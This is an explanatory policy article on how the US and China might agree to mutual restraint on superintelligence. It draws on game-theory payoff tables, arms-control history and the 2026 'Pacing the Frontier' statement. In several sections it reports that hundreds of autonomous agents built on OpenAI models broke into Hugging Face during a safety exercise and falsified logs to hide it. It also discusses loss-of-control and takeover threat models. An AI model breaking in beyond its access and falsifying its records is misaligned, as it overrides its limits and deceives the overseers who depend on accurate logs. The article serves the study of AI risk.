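# Bringing great powers to mutual restraint on superintelligence: diplomacy, commitment devices and incentives

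## What mutual restraint on superintelligence means

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Several American companies are openly trying to build it, and it has drawn interest in other countries. Mutual restraint is an arrangement in which rival governments each hold back on superintelligence on condition that the others do the same. As in arms control, the basic difficulty is that a government has to give up a possible advantage without being sure what its rival is doing now or will do later.

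In late 2026, the word "superintelligence" is used in two senses. President Trump now calls AI in general "super intelligence", and the White House uses that name for its talks with China, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. An official statement about superintelligence may therefore concern the chatbots and software agents already on sale. Researchers use the word in the narrower sense, and the arguments for and against restraint depend on it.

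### Why governments want it and fear it

If AI systems can do the work of skilled people, a country can turn capital into labour, and its economic strength comes to depend on how capable its systems are and how many chips it has to run them on. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out this economic argument and then a military one, that superintelligence speeds up all later weapons development. It distinguishes two levels of military advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its rivals while leaving nuclear deterrence alone, for instance with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance, perhaps through sensors that reveal every missile submarine or defences that stop whatever a rival fires back. Much of the literature calls this higher level a decisive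 strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others and keep doing so.

Whether anyone could get such a lead is an open question. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that the leading state would have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation to a level it could bear, which requires several difficult technical feats at once. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research institute RAND, expects superintelligence to come in many small steps, unevenly across fields, with years between many discoveries and any usable product, so that no single moment would give one country hegemony. But all three authors agree that a government may act on its fear of a decisive advantage whether or not the advantage is real.

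One fear is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer constrain what an AI system does. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) closely links this fear to the hope of military advantage. An AI able to overpower a great power's armed forces would also threaten its makers if it escaped their control. It could give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew very fast, because with slow growth rivals would see the danger in time to catch up or interfere. Very fast growth also leaves engineers the least time to work out how to control it. Small failures of control have already happened. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* recounts a Reuters report that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it.

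Another fear is that a rival gets superintelligence first and keeps control of it. This fear is the most likely to start a war, because it gives the weaker side a reason for a preventive attack, made to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Katzke and Futerman add a danger inside the winning country, where whoever ran the system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same overwhelming advantage over fellow citizens.

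### Three promises with one name

People use "restraint" for three different promises, and someone who favours one of them may well oppose another.

The most sweeping form of restraint is a promise not to build superintelligence, or at least to approach it more slowly. Katzke and Futerman, for example, describe an agreement in which states would not pursue a superintelligence project and could verify each other's compliance. They argue that such a project would look very different from civilian AI and be separate from the rest of the economy, and that verification has historically worked under those conditions. The separation seems less clear than they suggest, because the developers aiming at superintelligence are commercial companies that sell their models to the public.

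Patell and Guest use "restraint" only for a promise about how AI is used. A government would promise not to threaten the survival of other states, even if it later had AI systems that made this easy. For example, an American administration could publicly vow to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty. That vow would not slow AI development.

A promise not to attack a rival's AI programme is a different kind of restraint. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to preempt each other's AI progress, and that Washington adopt the commitment as official doctrine. He concedes that the two governments trust each other too little for such pledges to be enough on their own, and wants them to serve as a base for further measures.

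These promises restrict the two sides unequally. Only the country ahead could use superintelligence to threaten the other's survival, so the promise about use mostly restricts the leader. The country behind has more reason to strike its rival's data centres, so the promise not to attack restricts the follower more. The two governments could conceivably trade one promise for the other while both kept building as fast as they could. But promising not to attack makes a promise not to build superintelligence somewhat harder to enforce, because a government gives up one way of punishing a rival that breaks its promise and builds in secret.

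### Why rivals may race even if both prefer restraint

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two of its standard games recur in this debate. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, though both prefer joint restraint to a joint race. In an assurance game, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint if it is confident enough that the other will also hold back. The table ranks the four outcomes as Country A sees them. Country B's ranking is the same with the roles swapped.

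| | Country B holds back | Country B races |
|---|---|---|
| Country A holds back | Prisoner's dilemma: second best. Assurance game: best | Worst in both games |
| Country A races | Prisoner's dilemma: best. Assurance game: second best | Third best in both games |

In both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, Country A wants to race if Country B races, because holding back alone is its worst outcome. The games differ only in what Country A would do if it knew Country B was holding back. In the prisoner's dilemma, it would race ahead and win, so an agreement fails unless something removes the gain from cheating. In the assurance game, it would prefer to hold back too. Joint restraint and a joint race are then both stable, because neither country gains by changing course alone, so two governments that both want restraint can still end up racing out of mistrust.

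Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence is an assurance game, because the winner of a race would still face the risks of war, loss of control and tyranny at home. They explicitly assume that states care above all about survival. If that is right, the only benefit of sole possession is safety, which joint restraint also provides, so even a modest risk to the winner makes restraint the better choice. A government that also wants to dominate, or that trusts its engineers to keep control, may prefer winning to joint restraint. That government would be back in a prisoner's dilemma, even if its rival were still in an assurance game.

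A preference for restraint is also not enough, because a government that doubts its rival will hold back may still build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States is close to building it and sees a 10% chance of losing control if it goes ahead. If it abstains, it sees a 20% chance that China will build the technology, which it considers equally bad, so it goes ahead. If inspections cut the 20% to 5%, the same government would hold back.

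Some of the mistrust comes from the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer leave other states less safe, and they respond in kind, even if none of them wants conquest. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". He presents this as a defence of democracy, but Katzke and Futerman observe that such statements give Beijing and Moscow good reason to worry about their own security. Washington will then see whatever those governments do to protect themselves as a reason to hurry.

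The commitment problem is the difficulty of making a promise believable when the promiser may later gain by breaking it. It would remain even if each government could read the other's present intentions perfectly, because a government that gains power can get away with more. Patell and Guest consider an America that promises not to threaten anyone's survival. A penalty that looks severe today, such as a ruined reputation or the loss of a large sum of money, might look trivial to a government with a decisive strategic advantage. An aggressive government could therefore feign restraint until it had that advantage, then break its promise.

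The worry with a promise not to build superintelligence is breakout, in which one side secretly resumes restricted AI development while the other keeps to the agreement. The danger depends largely on the response window, the time a country has to detect a breakout and respond before it loses its strategic position.

The two general kinds of remedy are commitment devices and costly signals. A commitment device makes breaking a promise impossible or harmful to whoever breaks it. A costly signal is an action that reveals a government's intentions because a government with other intentions would be less willing to take it. Patell and Guest doubt that either could fully reassure a rival that was certain America would gain a decisive advantage and use it. They are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which the rival is unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether America will get it,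 and what America would do with it. With that much uncertainty, partial reassurance might be enough to prevent an attack.

### The strategies on offer and the main parties

Governments can choose among three broad strategies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues for racing to win, because he expects whoever has superintelligence to dominate whoever lacks it. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance, a condition they call mutual assured AI malfunction. Katzke and Futerman argue that states should agree to restraint and verify compliance.

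Some people combine these positions. Amodei now wants the AI industry to pace itself, but only within American companies' lead over China, which he wants to be as large as possible. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people in Washington with similar views had no clear answer when asked how big a lead would be enough. This is a serious weakness in any plan to get ahead first and slow down afterwards, because without a target size, the lead can always be bigger.

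The United States and China are the main parties because few other states could build superintelligence. An attempt would need AI laboratories, large data centres and a supply of advanced chips. The United States is the leader, the country ahead in AI capability, and China is the follower. The gap in computing capacity is wide. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest in China. Epoch AI, a research group, studies such sites from satellite imagery and permits. Its survey *AI data centers* includes a November 2026 estimate that puts Horinger's capacity at 7% of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip, and projects 141,000 by early 2028.

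Comparing two sites gives only a rough idea of how two countries compare. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* cites estimates from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the United States has roughly 16 times China's computing capacity for training AI, yet the leading Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind the American ones. The think tank says the Chinese models are this close partly because of distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Americans can therefore believe that their lead in computing will let them win a race, while the Chinese can believe they will catch up because their models are so close behind. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told a panel that this kind of competition complicates any talks on cooperation, according to VOA.

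As of December 2026, the US and China have agreed to hold talks on AI risks and to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported before the leaders' November meeting. Neither has agreed to slow down. Trump said before the September summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*.

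## What leaders believe about the danger, and how it changes their choices

Whether rivals face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game depends partly on how dangerous their leaders think superintelligence is. A president who sees little risk of catastrophe has good reason to break an agreement and win, but has much less reason if the project seems likely to end in disaster, because winning may then bring no benefit. Changing a leader's mind would take far fewer resources than inspections or sabotage. Researchers and AI companies spent much of 2026 trying to do so, but neither government has slowed development as a result.

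### Would a well-informed government race?

Katzke and Futerman argue from two beliefs that people who favour racing already hold, rather than from an estimate of how likely a disaster is. These beliefs are that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments know it. If both are true, China would have a reason to attack an American project, so they see only three situations in which the United States could race without a serious risk of war. China might not have noticed the stakes, but then the United States would have no rival to race against. The United States might hide the project, but its power use, construction and supply chains would probably reveal it. Or China might hold off because it expects to win, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no time for safety work.

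Katzke and Futerman illustrate the resulting game by giving each country 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and the country that held back gets 0. If q is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back earns 10q on average, while racing earns 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is therefore better whenever q is above one in nine, about 11%. They conclude that inspections could be far from perfect, and that an agreement between rational governments would need little enforcement. But the 11% threshold depends on their illustrative points, which make winning alone worth far less than joint restraint.

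Hendrycks and colleagues are at least as worried about losing control, and still find joint restraint implausible without the threat of force. The moratorium they criticise would halt development once tests reveal hazardous abilities, such as hacking or operating autonomously. Militaries want these abilities, so they would press their governments to carry on. Hendrycks and colleagues also think officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control rather than fall behind, much as people who said "Better dead than Red" during the Cold War preferred the risk of nuclear war to losing to an adversary. They contrast this with Arthur Compton, a physicist who worked on the first atomic bomb and would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that the test would ignite the atmosphere, as his colleagues feared it might.

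The military objection is strong against a ban on hacking tools, which armed forces can aim at an enemy. Katzke and Futerman accept this, since they expect arms control for AI in general to fail. The objection is weaker against a ban on superintelligence, because a system that nobody controls has no military use. The disagreement is then about whether leaders believe their own engineers could keep control.

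### How frightened a government has to be

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models both the military prize and the danger. Two countries, a leader and a follower in AI, consider an agreement to pause development, and each can keep to it or advance in secret. Each country values its survival at 1 and full strategic control at a further 4. If both pause or both race, each expects half the control, so it has 1 + 2 = 3 at stake. A country that races alone has all 5 at stake, and a country that pauses while its rival races has only 1. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. A catastrophe destroys everything of value, so each payoff is the amount at stake times the probability of avoiding catastrophe, minus the cost.

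| Outcome for one country | Risk of catastrophe | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint restraint | 0.10 | (1 − 0.10) × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Breakout (racing while the rival pauses) | 0.20 | (1 − 0.20) × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Joint race | 0.40 | (1 − 0.40) × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Waiting while the rival advances | 0.20 | (1 − 0.20) × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival pauses, breakout is worth 3.2 and pausing 2.5. If the rival races, racing is worth 1.0 and pausing 0.6. The government in this example accepts a one-in-five chance of catastrophe to win, the kind of gamble Hendrycks and colleagues fear.

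If leaders come to think a lone race is more dangerous, two of the four payoffs change. When p is the risk of catastrophe if exactly one country races, breakout yields 5(1 − p) − 0.8, or 4.2 − 5p, and waiting yields 0.8 − p. At p = 0.34, breakout yields 2.5, the same as joint restraint. Above 0.34, it yields less than joint restraint, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game.

The same formulas show how confident a government must then be that its rival will pause too. If q is again the probability that the rival pauses, the expected value of pausing is 2.5q + (0.8 − p)(1 − q), and that of racing is (4.2 − 5p)q + 1.0(1 − q). Pausing is better when q exceeds (0.2 + p) ÷ (6p − 1.5). At p = 0.36, for example, the threshold is 0.56 ÷ 0.66, or about 85%.

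| Risk when one country races alone (p) | Breakout pays | Waiting pays | Confidence needed that the rival will pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 3.2 | 0.60 | No level is enough |
| 0.30 | 2.7 | 0.50 | No level is enough |
| 0.34 | 2.5 | 0.46 | 100% |
| 0.36 | 2.4 | 0.44 | 85% |
| 0.38 | 2.3 | 0.42 | 74% |
| 0.40 | 2.2 | 0.40 | 67% |

The 0.34 threshold and these confidence levels are new calculations using Gan's formulas and illustrative inputs, and Gan does not report them. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values of survival and control. The table stops at 0.40 because Gan puts the risk of a joint race at 0.40 and assumes that one country racing is never more dangerous than two.

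In this example, raising leaders' estimate of the danger from 20% to 33% doesn't change their choice, because breakout is still better for them than joint restraint. At 40%, a government that would always have cheated will hold back if it is two-thirds sure its rival will too. Warnings could therefore seem to fail for a long time while still bringing leaders closer to restraint. Greater fear also means the two sides need less trust, so inspections don't have to reveal as much.

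The threshold rises with the value a leader puts on control. If full control is worth 2 instead of 4, breakout stops being worthwhile at a risk of 20%. If it is worth 8, the threshold is about 43%, which is above the risk of a joint race, so the leader is always tempted to break out. Katzke and Futerman assume that states care above all about survival, which amounts to giving control a very low value. Their argument and that of Hendrycks and colleagues can both be right, for different leaders.

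The country that is behind must believe the danger is greater than the leader must before it will accept joint restraint. Suppose the leader expects 55% of the control and the follower 45%, whether both pause or both race. Joint restraint is then worth less to the follower, so its threshold rises to about 38%, while the leader's falls to about 30%. This is one reason a proposal to stop where things stand may seem reasonable in Washington but unattractive in Beijing.

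Convincing one government is also not enough. Each government has to believe in the danger and believe that the other one does too. Suppose Country A puts the risk of a lone race at 40%, while Country B still puts it at 20%. Country B will race whatever Country A does. Country A would like to pause together, but if it knows what Country B thinks, it expects 0.4 from waiting and 1.0 from racing, so it races as well.

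A government may also think that its own engineers are careful and its rival's are reckless. If it puts the risk at 20% for its own project and 40% for the rival's, breakout is still worth 3.2 but waiting is worth only 0.4, so it has even more reason to race than in Gan's example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI. That seems right, but a leader could easily conclude that the safest course is for the more careful country to build superintelligence first. Better safety methods might have a similar effect, because they would make racing alone look safer and cheating more attractive.

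Leaders who fear a joint race much more than a lone one may not respond when a rival breaks out of a pause. If they put the risk of catastrophe at 20% when one country races alone but above about 53% when both race, they do better by waiting than by joining in. A rival that knew this could break out and expect no response. Gan finds the same problem using the risks in the scenario behind the model, where a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. The leader would again rather keep waiting than answer a breakout. The most useful warning is therefore that superintelligence would be dangerous even for a country with no competitor. A warning only about the hazards of racing might encourage the bolder side.

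### What scientists and companies have told governments

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a call to prohibit superintelligence until there was strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counts more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time. Few signatories helped build the leading systems, so a sceptical official could think that the companies know better.

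That became harder to assume on 28 July 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", soon after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. The signers wrote that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical tools and rules the world would need to control the speed of automated AI research.

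The number of signatures grew quickly. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list saved on the first day, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 the next day, and Simon Willison gives 1,324 in early August. Mowshowitz also quotes an early tally, based on employee counts from LinkedIn, in which about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's. These shares are small, but the signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies.

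The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network says that many of them wanted only the option of a pause. They want governments involved because a company that slowed down alone would fall behind less cautious competitors, and countries face the same problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a growing consensus among the people building AI.

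Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the statement was too soft. By his account, experts disagree about whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%, and the statement doesn't convey this. Mowshowitz defends the vagueness as necessary to get so many important signatures. In the worked example, a leader who believed the lower estimates would still break out, while one who believed the higher estimates would be far past the threshold for holding back. Because the statement gives no estimate, a leader can accept it and still assume the risk is low.

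On 12 September Amodei went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry must improve its models more slowly. He feared that AI systems were beginning to help build their successors, and took the Hugging Face break-in as a sign of what more capable systems might do. Under his plan, outside evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democracies would agree on standards and limits, and their governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian countries (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). He expected that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. Sam Altman of OpenAI endorsed his position, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also backed a more controlled pace, according to Anews' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China*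 (2026).

Chinese experts have also warned about the danger. In March 2024, Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award in computer science, and the technologist Zhang Ya-Qin joined Western scientists in Beijing in calling for limits on dangerous AI, including systems that could copy or improve themselves without human approval. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, made a more political argument in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (Fu, 2025). She wrote that cooperation on safety was urgent and complained that some countries were trying to shut down the places where it could happen. These experts share many of their Western colleagues' technical concerns, but it is hard to tell from outside whether their views have changed what Chinese leaders think.

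### How Trump and Beijing answered

Trump has responded to specific dangers, but he has consistently put the lead over China first. In spring 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model with unusual skill at hacking, worried many officials. NPR's *How Trump may be changing his stance on AI regulation* (Shivaram, 2026) reported that by May the president and people around him were speaking differently about AI, after more than a year of opposing regulation. Trump was due to sign an order to vet the most powerful models on 21 May, but he cancelled the signing a few hours beforehand. He told reporters that America was ahead of China and that he would do nothing to "get in the way of that lead", according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Trump pulls back AI vetting order* (2026).

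In June Trump signed a scaled-back order after all. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), it includes a voluntary programme in which the government tests powerful new models thirty days before release, and measures to strengthen cyber defences. Officials went well beyond voluntary testing. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that the government made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Trump's government will evidently accept commercial losses when it sees a concrete threat. But these measures only restricted who could use the models, and companies could still develop stronger ones.

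The day after "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, reporters asked Trump about the Hugging Face break-in. He said his administration was looking at controls and also making sure that America led (Sen, 2026, *Trump Considers AI Controls After OpenAI Breach*). He was much more dismissive of Amodei's essay. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said on 13 September, and he blamed "a lot of negative forces" for exaggerating risks that he said would never materialise, according to Anews.

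Trump gave his clearest answer on 26 September, just after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, when he told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". According to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), a republished Al Jazeera report, he compared warnings about AI to climate change and the Russia investigation, which he calls hoaxes, and said that people who want to slow down are trying to "stop our progress" because America is so far ahead of China. The same report says he also ruled out close cooperation, arguing that a country that is ahead does not open up its technology to its rival.

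In the terms of Gan's model, Trump thinks the risk is low and the value of control is high, and either belief alone could be enough to make him race. An adviser who wanted to dissuade him would therefore have to change both. His record suggests that a demonstrated danger with an obvious victim affects him more than a forecast.

Chinese officials speak about the danger much more readily. At the White House in September, Xi said that China and the United States had a responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control", as DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* reports. In June the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning had called AI a new issue that humanity must face together, and warned against letting it slide into confrontation, according to China Daily. Business Today's *Trump Xi meet* takes such remarks as evidence that Beijing's priorities differ from Washington's.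 They may differ, but asking for human control commits China to nothing specific. Trump's account of his May talks with Xi is also less reassuring. In Anews' *Trump says he discussed AI safeguards with China’s Xi* (2026), Trump recalls Xi saying that the two countries were "fighting for it".

Beijing responded unenthusiastically to a question about slowing down. On 14 September a journalist asked the foreign ministry about the calls by Amodei, Musk and others for a slowdown, and about Amodei's claim that Chinese AI threatened American security. The spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered that AI concerned the common well-being of humanity and that all parties should promote its open and inclusive development. He said that spreading threat narratives and provoking confrontation would only disrupt global governance and serve nobody's interests. Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being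 of all humanity* includes no comment from him on whether China would slow down if America did. The question mixed a proposal with an accusation, so his reply is weak evidence of how Beijing would treat a proposal on its own.

### Has scientific evidence ever moved leaders?

The usual example of success is the protection of the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed industrial countries to halve their use of the main chemicals by the end of the century. In 1990 governments agreed to phase out those chemicals. Nearly every country eventually took part,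 and Gan counts the protocol among the agreements that show rivals can restrain themselves.

The evidence is mixed on whether the ozone hole frightened leaders into acting. The order of events suggests it did, but Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* that the talks left the Antarctic findings aside because scientists had not yet established their cause. The negotiators relied on forecasts of gradual worldwide ozone loss. Other factors also favoured an agreement. American companies already faced possible regulation at home and wanted their foreign competitors to face it too. DuPont, the largest producer, expected to be able to sell substitutes. The US government's own analysis put the benefits of cutting ozone-depleting chemicals, mainly from fewer cancers, far above the costs.

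Science had a clearer effect after 1987. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone was already falling over populated regions and that CFCs were the likely cause of the Antarctic hole. Within weeks DuPont announced it would stop making them. Margaret Thatcher, a trained chemist whose government had resisted deep cuts, hosted a conference in London in 1989 to press for stronger ones. The panel's findings probably hastened the full phase-out, though cheaper substitutes were arriving at the same time.

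The ozone case supports the modest claim that measured damage can persuade leaders to tighten an agreement that already suits them. It is a weaker guide to superintelligence because no country could dominate the world by making refrigerants. In Gan's terms, the value of control was close to zero, and the United States would have gained from cutting these chemicals even if some other countries had not. The danger from AI is also harder to measure. Scientists could watch the ozone layer thin for years while there was still time to save it. The nearest equivalent for AI is an incident such as the Hugging Face break-in, which showed that a loss of control is possible but gave little evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

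### When a warning sounds like a trick

A rival may hear any warning as an attempt to slow it down, and Amodei's essay made that reading very easy. He called for a slowdown and also asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that he wrote both that a Chinese lead would pose a grave danger to the world and that a global slowdown would require China's cooperation. A Chinese official reading this could reasonably conclude that America meant to restrain China whether or not America restrained itself.

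Chinese state media drew that conclusion at once. A Global Times column accused the American companies of wanting to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance, according to The Insider, a Russian news site summarising a Washington Post report. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, evidently believes in the danger but distrusts the Americans who warn about it. He wrote that some countries use talk of national security as cover for restricting others' access to advanced technology. Castillo and Chan note that in a recent article he had also called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks.

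This suspicion is older than AI. Geopolitechs' *Legal adviser of China's foreign ministry*, written by a former practitioner of international law, blames it for the failure to negotiate any international law for cyberspace, because each side assumes the other's proposals hide a strategic aim. It also arises within a country. Trump's complaint that advocates of slowing down want to stop American progress is much the same as Beijing's, although he was talking mostly about Americans.

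A listener who suspects a trick can ask how likely the warning would be if there were no danger. Suppose a Chinese official thinks there is a 20% chance that American engineers have found a serious problem, and is sure they would speak up if they had. If the official thinks there is an 80% chance they would give the same warning without a problem, hearing it raises the 20% estimate only to about 24%. If that chance is 10%, the estimate rises to about 71%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the speaker's motives matter so much. People who already wanted chip controls had a reason to write Amodei's essay whether or not the danger was real.

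Warnings that go against the speaker's interests should therefore carry more weight. The signers of "Pacing the Frontier" asked for tools that could one day restrain their own employers, and they made no demand of China. Even so, an established company may gain from rules that also hold back its challengers, and Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of seeking regulation for its own benefit. American officials could make a warning more believable by keeping it separate from requests for export controls, or by being the first to accept the limit they propose for China. Because accepting the limit first would shrink the American lead, Beijing might take it seriously, but Trump is unlikely to do it.

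Leaders don't have to trust a rival's motives to believe evidence that their own side can check. If American researchers published the conditions under which their systems had escaped control, Chinese researchers could try to reproduce the result on their own models, which are only months behind, and report it to their leaders. Some details would have to stay secret, since instructions for provoking a break-in could also help an attacker.

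## What each government believes about the other's intentions

A Chinese official who takes an American warning about AI for a trick is judging American intentions, and Americans make similar judgements about Chinese calls for cooperation. Either side can provoke a frightened rival by mistaking its fear for greed, or encourage a greedy rival by assuming it is only afraid.

### How a defensive state comes to look aggressive

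Before the First World War, Britain kept a navy large enough to protect its shipping, but that navy could also cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, warned the king that it could open the way to an invasion of Britain, whereas no naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) agrees that the German fleet was a weapon against Britain, but argues that the British often overlooked how much their own navy threatened Germany.

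Jervis thinks fear of being exploited is the main driver of the security dilemma. A country that can survive a rival's cheating can wait and see rather than react to every ambiguous move. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could watch upheavals on the Continent fairly calmly from its island, while Austria, surrounded by strong neighbours, felt it had to intervene early. If a short lead in superintelligence could be decisive, the United States and China would both, like Austria, feel pressure to act early.

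Countries have much less reason to mistrust each other when they can defend themselves with weapons that are nearly useless for attack, such as fixed fortifications. Defensive states can then recognise one another by what they build. AI offers little such evidence, since the same data centre can train a chatbot, a hacking tool or a system that designs weapons. But Jervis also notes that governments worry more about a rival's new transport links if these have no commercial value, because only a military purpose could explain them. By that standard, a huge training project with no customers should alarm a rival much more than a commercial one of the same size.

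### Two models with opposite advice

In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis described two ways in which such misjudgements lead to war, which MIT OpenCourseWare's course handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* compares. In the spiral model, a government punishes its rival, hoping to improve its behaviour. The rival becomes angry or afraid and behaves worse, and the first government concludes that it was too mild. Two countries with only minor differences can end up at war this way, so the advice is to conciliate. In the deterrence model, a government makes concessions in the same hope. The rival thinks its threats worked and demands more. When the government finally stands firm, the rival doesn't believe it and goes too far, so the advice is not to give way.

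American controls on chip exports could fit either model. If China is mostly afraid, tighter controls will make it trust Washington less and push it to build its own chips. If China wants dominance, relaxing the controls would give it computing power and teach it that pressure works.

The handout suggests several questions for telling the two situations apart. One is whether the rival knows that its aims are larger than it admits. A rival that knows this will take any concession as weakness, while one that sincerely thinks its demands are fair is less likely to. Concessions to a strong country are riskier, since it can more easily believe that it frightened the other side. Concessions that add to the rival's power are also riskier, because it may then want things it could not have hoped for before. Advanced chips add much more to a rival's power than a shared method for testing models does.

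These questions are hard to answer from outside. Jervis (2001) writes in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* that the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or fear of loss, and that historians need the archives to tell which. It now seems clear that Stalin approved North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 only because he was sure the Americans would not resist, but Western leaders took the invasion as evidence that he would run high risks to expand.

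Jervis also describes a "deep" security dilemma, which persists even if each side understands the other's intentions accurately. If each country feels safe only with the larger army, no agreement can make both feel safe, even if safety is all they want. The United States and China would be in the same position if the American government needed a large AI lead to feel safe and the Chinese government could not feel safe while it was behind.

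One precaution is to decide beforehand what evidence would count against your own view. Domsalla's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics Precis* quotes this advice from the 1976 book it summarizes. An American who thinks China is racing might choose a halt to China's largest training projects that foreign observers could inspect, while one who thinks it isn't might choose the discovery of a large secret training project.

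### When a conciliatory move builds trust

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, showed that a country can prove itself trustworthy to a suspicious rival by making a conciliatory move that a trustworthy country would be willing to make and an exploitative one would not. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out the model. Two countries meet twice, and each time they can cooperate or compete. Each country is either defensive (trustworthy) or exploitative, and knows its own type but not the other's. A defensive country values joint cooperation at 2 and taking advantage of a cooperative rival at 1, while an exploitative country values joint cooperation at 1 and taking advantage at 2. Either type gets 0 if both compete, and −1 if it cooperates while its rival competes. The stakes of the second meeting are fixed, but those of the first can be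 higher or lower.

Suppose each country thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other is defensive. Each expects a defensive rival to cooperate at their first meeting and an exploitative one to compete. At the second meeting, each trusts its rival only if it cooperated at the first. The table shows the total payoff each type can expect from its opening move.

| Stakes of the first meeting | Defensive country: cooperate first / compete first | Exploitative country: cooperate first / compete first | Result |
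|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.67 / 0.13 | 0.53 / 0.27 | Both types want to cooperate, so cooperation proves little |
| 1 | 0.67 / 0.33 | 0.33 / 0.67 | Only the defensive type cooperates |
| 3 | 0.67 / 1.00 | −0.33 / 2.00 | Neither type cooperates |

A country can show that its intentions are defensive by cooperating when the stakes are moderate. If the stakes are low, an exploitative country might cooperate too, because it gives up little and can cheat later when more is at stake. If they are high, even a defensive country would find cooperating too risky. Kydd proved that a suitable middle range exists however little the countries trust each other.

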